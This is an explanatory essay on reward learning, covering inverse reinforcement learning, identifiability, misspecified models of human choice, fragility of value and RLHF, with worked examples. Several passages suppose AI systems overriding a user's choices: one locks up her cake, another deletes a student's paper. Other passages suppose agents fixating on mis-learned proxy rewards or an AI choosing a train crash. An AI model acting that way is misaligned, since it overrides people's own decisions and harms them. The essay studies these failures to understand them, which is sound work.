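Suppose Maya's true rewards are 2 for walking to the café, 4 for going on to the office and 5 for walking directly to the office. Let the potentials be 3 for home, 10 for the café and 0 for the office, with γ = 0.9.

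| Step | R | Amount added | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 8 |
| Café to office | 4 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −6 |
| Home to office | 5 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 |

Under R, the café route has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, and the direct route has 5. Under R', the café route has 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6, and the direct route has 2. Both returns are lower by 3, which is the potential of home, so the café route is still better by 0.6.

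The two rewards agree because Maya later loses any potential she gains. Arriving at the café adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Leaving subtracts 10, but one step later, when 10 counts for only 9. The same cancellation happens at every state along any route, leaving only the potential of the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that rescaling is the only other change guaranteed not to, unless we know more about the environment.

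Anyone who read R' on its own would think Maya loves getting to the café and hates walking from there to work, but she likes both. We learn little from a single reward until we combine it with the rewards before and after it. This weakens one of the advantages Leike and colleagues saw in reward functions, that people can inspect one to learn what an agent is optimizing for.

### When the data are good enough for the purpose

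An algorithm doesn't need to find the exact reward function if every reward function it can't distinguish from the true one would lead to the same result. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a general test.

Suppose we had unlimited data of one kind, such as a record of Maya's route on every morning of an endless career. We can group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. We can then learn from the data which group contains her true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. We can also group reward functions by how we intend to use them. If we want to recommend a route, two reward functions belong in the same group when they lead to the same recommendation. The data are sufficient for our intended use if reward functions that would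 produce the same data always belong to the same group under this second grouping.

In symbols, let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result we want to compute from it. The data suffice for that use when, for any two reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose Maya could also walk through a park. In one reward function, the returns are 5.6 for the café route, 5 for the direct route and 1 for the park. In another, the direct route has a return of 1 and the park 5. If she always takes the café route, her behaviour fits both functions, so we can't infer from it which is right. We can still recommend the best route, but not the second best.

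This is the general situation when a person always chooses optimally. Skalse and colleagues show that the data can't rule out any change to the reward that keeps the same best actions in every state. The data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the data are not generally enough to rank all the other policies, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions. That ranking matters when training stops short of the best policy, as with the half-trained writing assistant.

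The result for optimal behaviour also assumes that someone with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. With this assumption, Maya's habits rule out the zero reward, because it would make all her actions equally good and she would sometimes walk directly to work. Without the assumption, the data may not even identify which policies are best.

People who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about their reward than people who always choose the best action. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and then acting optimally. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, Maya would take the café route on 65% of mornings if its advantage were 0.6, but if its advantage were 6, she would take the direct route only about once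 in 400 mornings. The frequency of her mistakes therefore shows how much better one route is, which we couldn't infer if she always chose the better one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither affects how policies rank in the environment where the person was observed, so the learned reward ranks every policy correctly there. The same is true of the version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with chance events.

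A reward can also be inferred from comparisons, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. Developers who train language models on comparisons usually assume that people make more mistakes when the returns are close. Under this assumption, if people can compare a single step with no step at all, the data determine the reward for that step exactly. For example, if a person prefers the step 88% of the time and β, which measures how reliably they choose the higher return, is 1, the step's reward must be about 2. If people never make mistakes, their comparisons may reveal only how they rank the stretches of behaviour, which isn't enough to infer their preferences when results depend on chance.

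| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to rank all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same best actions | No, except in special cases |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the results of an action | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
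| Noisy comparisons of histories of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of histories of any length | In some environments, the relative sizes of the rewards | Not always |

Noisy data are this informative only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and there are enough data to measure frequencies precisely. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a realistic, limited amount of data would reveal.

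### Using a learned reward somewhere else

A main reason to learn a reward function, instead of copying what someone does, is to use it in situations where nobody has demonstrated what to do. Those are also the situations where the remaining ambiguity about the reward can do harm.

Tom either cycles to work or takes the train, and has to decide before he knows whether it will rain. It rains on half of all mornings. His true rewards are 8 for a dry ride, 0 for a wet one and 3 for the train. Cycling averages 4, so he prefers it to the train. The table compares his true rewards with two other sets of rewards that fit his behaviour equally well. The last three columns give the average reward for cycling.

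| Reward function | Dry ride | Wet ride | Train | Rain on 50% of mornings | Rain on 10% | Rain on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Indifferent to rain | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fond of rain | 0 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

As long as Tom stays in his town, it makes no difference which of the three reward functions an algorithm learns. All three favour the bicycle by 1 on average, so a Boltzmann-rational Tom with β = 1 would cycle on 73% of mornings under any of them. But if he moves to a town where it rains on 90% of mornings, he should take the train, and a system that had learned either of the other two reward functions would recommend cycling. In a town where it rains on 10% of mornings, a system that had learned that he likes rain would wrongly recommend the train.

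Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily wrong. If the probabilities of an action's results change even slightly, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. Suppose rain now falls on 49% of mornings instead of 50%. A reward of −196 for a dry ride and 204 for a wet one averages 4 in the old climate but 0 in the new one, so the system would switch Tom to the train.

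Small changes are this dangerous only if the algorithm can assign such extreme rewards. If every reward had to be between −10 and 10, the change from 50% to 49% could move the average for cycling by at most 0.12, and Tom would still cycle. But such a limit wouldn't prevent the mistakes in the table, where all the rewards are modest.

Many algorithms avoid this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. Tom would then have a single reward of 4 for cycling, but only under the assumption that he doesn't mind the rain.

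Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels out only for the γ used to calculate it. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, Maya's true rewards give 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for the café route and 5 for the direct one, so she should now walk directly. The shaped rewards give 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5 for the café route and 2 for the direct one, so the café route still scores higher. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, even a small change in the discount factor removes the guarantee that the learned reward leads to the right policy.

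The remedy is again to watch people in more than one environment. Suppose Tom, still with β = 1, spends some time in the drier town and cycles there on 98.5% of mornings. His choices imply that cycling is worth 1 more than the train on average in the first town and 4.2 more in the second. Both averages can hold only if a dry ride is worth 5 more than the train and a wet ride 3 less. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove more generally that if people's choices are noisy in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes, observing them in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

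If no second set of observations is available, somebody has to choose between policies that the data support equally well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a principled way to pick an "average" one. That may be a sensible hedge, but we still wouldn't know whether Tom minds the rain.

The ambiguity in IRL is therefore real but limited, provided we know how the person's choices depend on the reward. In a familiar environment, noisy choices determine the ranking of every policy, and in a new one we can say what else we would need to observe. But the two standard models of noisy choice can imply different rewards for the same behaviour, so we need to know which model is right before we can infer what the person wants. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places. One splits off at the first junction, and the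 other two share a road before dividing later. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas a driver who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If we see a driver do that, the junction-by-junction model implies that the driver likes all three routes equally, while the maximum-entropy model implies that the separate route has a reward about 0.7 higher than either of the others.

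## Inferring a reward when the person's rationality is unknown

People also make systematic mistakes, which neither model of noisy choice allows for. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, as most people do. But an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

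We can't infer both people's aims and their mistakes from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't separate the two, however much of it we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward together explain her policy π if

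p(R) = π.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so more observation can't help.

Suppose Leila can have cake or fruit after dinner, and has cake every day. At least four pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an assistant maximizing this reward would serve |
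|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always does the same thing | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Weak-willed: takes the sweetest thing within reach | 0 | 1, because it is healthy | Fruit |

Most of us would take only the greedy and weak-willed planners seriously, and would choose between them by looking at what else Leila does. If she asks her partner to hide the cake, she probably wants to stop eating it. But the greedy pair also fits this request, because its reward is 1 for whatever Leila would do in each situation and 0 for everything else. The anti-greedy pair has a reward of −1 for whatever she would do. If it were correct, she would always be choosing the worst available option, and an assistant that accepted it would try to stop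 everything she does.

Any reward function fits any policy. A planner p could produce Leila's policy π whatever reward R it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R, including a reward for collecting stamps. Watching Tom in a second town could show us whether he minds the rain because we knew how his choices depended on his reward. We don't know this about Leila, so watching her in a second town only gives us more behaviour to explain in the same ways.

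### Half of the worst case

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that acting cautiously does little to help an assistant that doesn't know what Leila wants. A policy's regret under a reward function is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. Every policy, however cautious, has a regret under some reward function that is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

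The theorem holds because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Suppose a policy has a return of V under R, where the best possible return is V_max and the worst is V_min. Its regret under R is V_max − V. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one of them must be half that total or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between the best and worst returns gives the theorem.

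For one dessert, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always serves cake has this regret if Leila's reward is −1 for cake and 1 for fruit. If it tosses a coin instead, its average reward is 0 with these rewards or the reverse, so its regret is 1. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, so an assistant that assumes nothing about Leila's planner cannot guarantee a better result than tossing a coin.

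### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for Leila's policy is a million bits long. Any pair that explains her needs a program of about that length or more, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns it into a program for her policy. The first three pairs in the table are hardly longer than the policy itself. The planner that ignores the reward is just the policy with a zero attached. The greedy pair adds two short instructions, one to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and one to choose the highest reward. If K is the length of the shortest program, then for any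 pair (p, R) that explains Leila,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where "degenerate" refers to those first three pairs and c is the length of a few short instructions.

A similar argument applies to opposite rewards. If a planner p and a reward R together explain Leila's behavior, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before using it. This change adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity is almost no help in deciding whether her reward is R or −R.

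Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and sketch a proof that degenerate pairs remain among the simplest. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the first three pairs, in which one part is trivial, but we could still meet the requirement by using the planner that ignores the reward in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

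### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation of Leila's behaviour and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which short programs can perform operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

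Given such a language, they proved that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest explanation, and that a reward and its opposite are about equally complex. They conjectured but did not prove that the pair that matches human judgments about rationality is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The conjecture matters because the proof allows the sensible pair to be up to c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. Under the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter, it would be about a million times more probable than any one of the degenerate pairs, and a preference for simplicity would work after all.

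Armstrong and Mindermann give three kinds of evidence for the conjecture. One is that a sensible pair would need a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible planner would have to include the exact strength of this effect for each product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

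They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever judged it sensible. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

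This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but much of the detail about chocolate and wine is already in the policy, which every pair has to reproduce. The evidence about disagreement is more relevant because it suggests that a sensible pair requires information that isn't in the policy.

### How people read each other's aims

Armstrong and Mindermann answer the objection that people infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree, by arguing that the theorem applies to people too. In their view, Leila's friends can tell whether she wants to give up cake only because they share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They relate this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't establish what ought to be the case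 without a further premise.

The theorem therefore still allows for learning what people want, but somebody has to supply a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would be sufficient.

One candidate is that how a person reaches a decision reveals what she wants. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. If we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know which reward she had. But we would first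 have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, and we can't determine that from her behaviour either.

Another candidate is that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower. Many apparent biases might then be sensible shortcuts, at least in the environments where people evolved. Leila's taste for sugar would have served her well when food was scarce. Armstrong and Mindermann think we could in theory learn a lot about human planners from this assumption, but they expect that to be extremely hard in practice. The assumption also requires people's goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, and they clearly don't. Leila may care about her health without caring how many descendants she has.

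Even the right pair can lead an assistant to override Leila's choices. If it correctly concludes that she is weak-willed and values her health, it could increase her reward by, for example, locking up the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann show in a simple model that an AI system that maximizes an imperfectly rational person's reward always gains by overriding her choices if it can. The planner and reward don't include her interest in making her own decisions unless somebody adds it to the reward.

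### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's biases while making as few assumptions as possible. Guessing the bias is risky. If an algorithm wrongly concluded that the graduate student overvalues immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

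The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function as input and produced a policy. Researchers could adjust either the network or the reward until the policy matched the observed behaviour. Simulated agents stood in for people, moving around a grid towards rewarding squares and away from harmful ones. Some agents gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others planned only a few steps ahead.

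Shah and colleagues needed two assumptions to avoid the impossibility result. The first was that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because minimizing the opposite of a reward produces the same behavior as maximizing the reward, and an agent could do either consistently. The second assumption took one of two forms. In one, the researchers already knew the agent's reward in some tasks, so they could train a model of its planning on those tasks and then use the model to infer the reward in the rest. In the other, they assumed that the agent was close to optimal and learned the planning model and the reward together.

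The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and this made the inferred rewards worse by far more than learning the bias improved them. Better networks than those available in 2019 could reduce this problem, but the extra assumptions would still be necessary. For instance, to know Leila's reward in some tasks, somebody has to have decided what she wants in them.

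### Language models as a source of assumptions

People often write about one another's aims and failings, so a language model trained on human text may have absorbed many of the assumptions that Leila's friends share. Novels and advice columns often describe people who eat cake and regret it, but hardly anyone writes about a person who picks the worst option at every moment. Training on such text could work like a change of programming language, making weak will easy to express and anti-greedy planning hard. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, since it holds only for languages without such a bias.

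However, text is also behaviour. Someone who writes that she wants to eat less cake could have a planner that makes her write the opposite of what she wants. We dismiss this possibility only because we assume that people's statements about their aims are usually evidence of those aims. A developer who relies on a language model makes the same assumption, which is reasonable even though no amount of text can establish it.

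The model would also learn conflicting assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. A model trained on everybody's judgments could likewise explain Leila's behaviour differently depending on how somebody describes it. The accuracy of its explanations is an empirical question, and predicting what her friends would say only partly answers it. A proper test would need people whose aims are known independently, which again requires an assumption about how to identify those aims.

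### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people make decisions and accept that it isn't exactly right. Skalse and Abate think psychology and machine learning can improve such models but will never make them perfect. How much the remaining error matters depends on whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

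Assuming the wrong type of bias can cause serious errors in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly treating them as Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implied that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one.

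*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. The model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates none. If we only want to know the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person always takes the best action more often than any other. Suppose Maya takes the café route on 65% of mornings, the park on 25% out of habit, and the direct road on 10%, although she would be happier on the direct road than in the park. An algorithm based on the Boltzmann model would correctly recommend the café route but wrongly rank the park second.

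If we assume that people follow the Boltzmann model, we can still infer the correct ranking of all policies when our value of β is wrong, but not when the model is wrong in any other way. β measures how reliably people choose the better option. Assuming β = 2 when it is really 1 halves every inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking.

If the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are wrong, no standard model guarantees that the inferred reward will even lead to the right optimal policy. The discount factor is a particular concern because designers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future give widely varying estimates.

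These results left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answered this question using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, we can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

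In an example adapted from theirs, a person walks on a slippery floor. When she steps to the right, she lands directly to the right or on one of the two diagonals on that side, each with probability 1/3. She keeps stepping right because each of these moves is worth 1 to her. An algorithm that assumes the floor isn't slippery correctly infers that moving directly right is worth 1. But it treats the diagonals as impossible, so it could give them any reward. If it gives each of them −2, a step to the right averages −1 on the real floor. If it also gives moves to the left the opposite rewards, a step to the left averages 1, and it would recommend going left.

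The guarantee can also fail when the algorithm is right about the environment but slightly wrong about the behaviour. Someone with β = 1 who gains 0.01 from choosing tea over coffee will choose tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies would reverse the inferred preference. The mistake is harmless here because neither person cares much about the choice. However, Skalse and Abate proved that requiring all rewards to be of a certain size doesn't restore the guarantee, because most of a large reward can consist of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

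### Conditions under which the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also started with a negative result. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, any set of observations could have come from someone who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but has a very different reward. They proved this by constructing a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only in tiny regions around the observed actions, but they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

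They then proved that the error in the reward is bounded under two conditions. The data must single out one reward function. The person's real behaviour and the assumed model must also both be strongly log-concave, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the parameters of the reward, it must curve downwards everywhere at some minimum rate c. Under these conditions,

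average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people give a better guarantee.

Under log-concavity, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should never switch to vanilla as the reward for chocolate increases. Many choices work like this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

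Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and then on real people. Ten volunteers played a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the volunteers. As they shifted the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

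Skalse and Abate object that the data almost never identify a single reward function, and that Hong and colleagues measure error in the wrong way. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. For example, one function might value tea slightly above coffee, and the other coffee slightly above tea. The squared difference can also be large when the two functions rank policies in the same order.

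The guarantee can also be very weak. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for people who discount the future more than the model assumes. In a grid like theirs, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor gives a limit of 500, which excludes almost nothing, so their experiments are better evidence than the limit. But each experiment inferred only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, which leaves little room for the kind of error Skalse and Abate describe. A reward function for human values would have far more unknowns.

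### Rewards that treat means as ends

An algorithm can also go wrong by misunderstanding why someone wants something. Leila may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes them or because she thinks they are healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the second case is the dangerous one, because an algorithm may reward eating vegetables as an end in itself when Leila values it as a means to health.

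Marklund and colleagues constructed a simple environment where a small error of this kind is disastrous, even though it encourages the agent to take the right steps. To illustrate it, suppose a runner gets a reward of 0 for an ordinary day, −1 for a day of hard training and 100 for a race. She can race only on the day after training. After a race, she has to wait 98 days on average before she can train again. If she races whenever she can, each cycle lasts about 100 days and brings a total reward of 99, or about 0.99 a day.

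Now suppose the learned reward for a day of training is 2 instead of −1, an error of only 3 points on a scale where a race is worth 100. Racing whenever possible earns 102 in 100 days, or 1.02 a day. Training every day without racing earns 2 a day. An agent maximizing this reward would train forever, which gives the runner −1 a day, the lowest average possible.

This happens because the runner can't often reach what she really wants, but can repeat an unpleasant step towards it as often as she likes. Potential shaping also adds a reward for progress, but it avoids the problem because the agent later loses whatever potential it gained, whereas a learned reward for training is not deducted later.

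Marklund and colleagues show how a standard method could learn such a reward. Suppose people judge a short piece of behaviour partly by where it leads, but the algorithm assumes they count only the rewards within it. If people compare single steps this way, the reward learned from unlimited data equals, apart from a constant, the value function, which forecasts future reward. In the three-state environment, an agent that maximizes this learned reward gets stuck on the means.

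The proof that even a slight error leads to disaster covers only that environment, though something similar has happened in practice. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value short periods without compulsive behaviour. It might repeat short exercises forever, because a cured patient would no longer need them.

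### How much a small error can matter

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite the impossibility result as one reason people's values are hard to specify, then ask what happens if we specify them almost perfectly. In their model, developers test whether an AI system's values are close enough to human values. If the system passes, it optimizes the world more and more strongly. The system's values count as catastrophic if this optimization always drives the expected human value of the outcome to the lowest possible level.

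In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, the two settings that send one train on an unnecessary detour at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that makes the trains crash at 0. If the system assigns the same values to the first three settings but a value of 1 to the crash, its values are correct for three of the four settings, or 75%, and it will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a system's values could be correct for 99.9% of them and it could still choose the worst one.

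Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, any test that allows even one wrong value can let a catastrophic system through. Perfect outcomes provide some protection, because a catastrophic system must also be wrong about every one of them. If people considered 100 of the 1,024 settings perfect and didn't give all the others the same value, a catastrophic system would need at least 101 wrong values.

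When outcomes vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. A system's values can match human values almost everywhere but have a spike at the worst possible outcome, and that spike can always be narrow enough for the system to pass the test.

Cross and colleagues also consider a system whose objective includes everything people care about, but with different weights. A restaurant's AI system might optimize for both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It will choose only efficient plans, meaning that no other plan is better on one count and no worse on the other. But depending on its weights, it might serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction. They prove that the possible damage depends on the worst efficient plan. If people would be content with any efficient plan, the wrong weights do little harm.

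These theorems all show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues describe their spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural of the values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce. Whether a preference for simple functions would make spikes unlikely depends on the programming language used to define simplicity, as with the explanations of Leila's behaviour.

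## Turning people's comparisons into a single score

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers rather than infer rewards from their daily habits. This removes some of the guesswork in cases like Leila's cake, because a rater who picks an answer is at least trying to identify the better one. But the comparisons come from many people, and fitting one score to all of them means resolving their disagreements somehow, even if no one has thought about how.

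### The steps of RLHF

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three stages. In the first, developers train a language model to follow instructions. For the team with the honest and kind assistant, the other two go like this:

1. The team picks a prompt, such as the request for advice on a business plan that will probably fail.
2. The language model writes two answers, one blunt and one gentle.
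3. A rater reads both and picks one.
4. After collecting many such choices, the team fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number.
5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

Raters often give more information than the reward model receives. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude placed each pair on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, while other developers use five points with a tie in the middle. Almost everyone then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, so a rater who finds the gentle answer appalling supplies the same data as one who barely prefers the blunt answer.

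RLHF is now only one part of training a chatbot. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where they don't need anyone's opinion. Lambert thinks the comparisons mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The balance between honesty and kindness is one such quality.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

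probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. This formula is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two options, so as a model of people it has the same failings.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison, the training algorithm calculates a loss, which is larger the less probable the model considered the rater's choice:

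loss = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

If the blunt answer scores 1 point higher than the gentle one, the loss is 0.31 for a rater who chooses the blunt answer and 1.31 for a rater who chooses the gentle one. When 73 out of 100 raters choose the blunt answer, the total loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. Widening the gap further would reduce the loss on those 73 choices by less than it added on the other 27. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

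A 73% share can come about in two ways. Every rater might lean towards the blunt answer but pick the gentle one 27% of the time by mistake. Or 73% of raters might always want the blunt answer and 27% always want the gentle one. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth, which fits the first case but not the second.

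### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose raters choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by 70% to 30%. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share. Each answer wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so if raters compare every pair equally often, it wins 50% overall. Equal scores predict that same 50%, so the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, even though raters had a clear preference in each.

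Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person is perfectly consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century. If all three majorities are 70%, some raters must be inconsistent, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so consistent raters can produce majorities that average at most two-thirds.

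*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. But the Bradley–Terry model doesn't necessarily find such scores, even when they exist.

### How one score combines people who disagree

Suppose the team adds a balanced answer, which names the fatal flaw kindly. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers blunt, balanced, gentle, from best to worst. The other 40% strongly dislike the blunt answer and rank them balanced, gentle, blunt. If the team compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores are 0 for the blunt answer, 0.31 for the balanced one and −1.24 for the gentle one.

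| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt or balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt or gentle | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced or gentle | 100% | 82% |

The balanced answer ranks first, although most raters prefer the blunt answer to it. The balanced answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt answer and all of its comparisons with the gentle one. That averages 70%, compared with 60% for the blunt answer. Nobody ranks the gentle answer first, but if the team had left it out, the blunt answer would have scored 0.41 higher than the balanced one.

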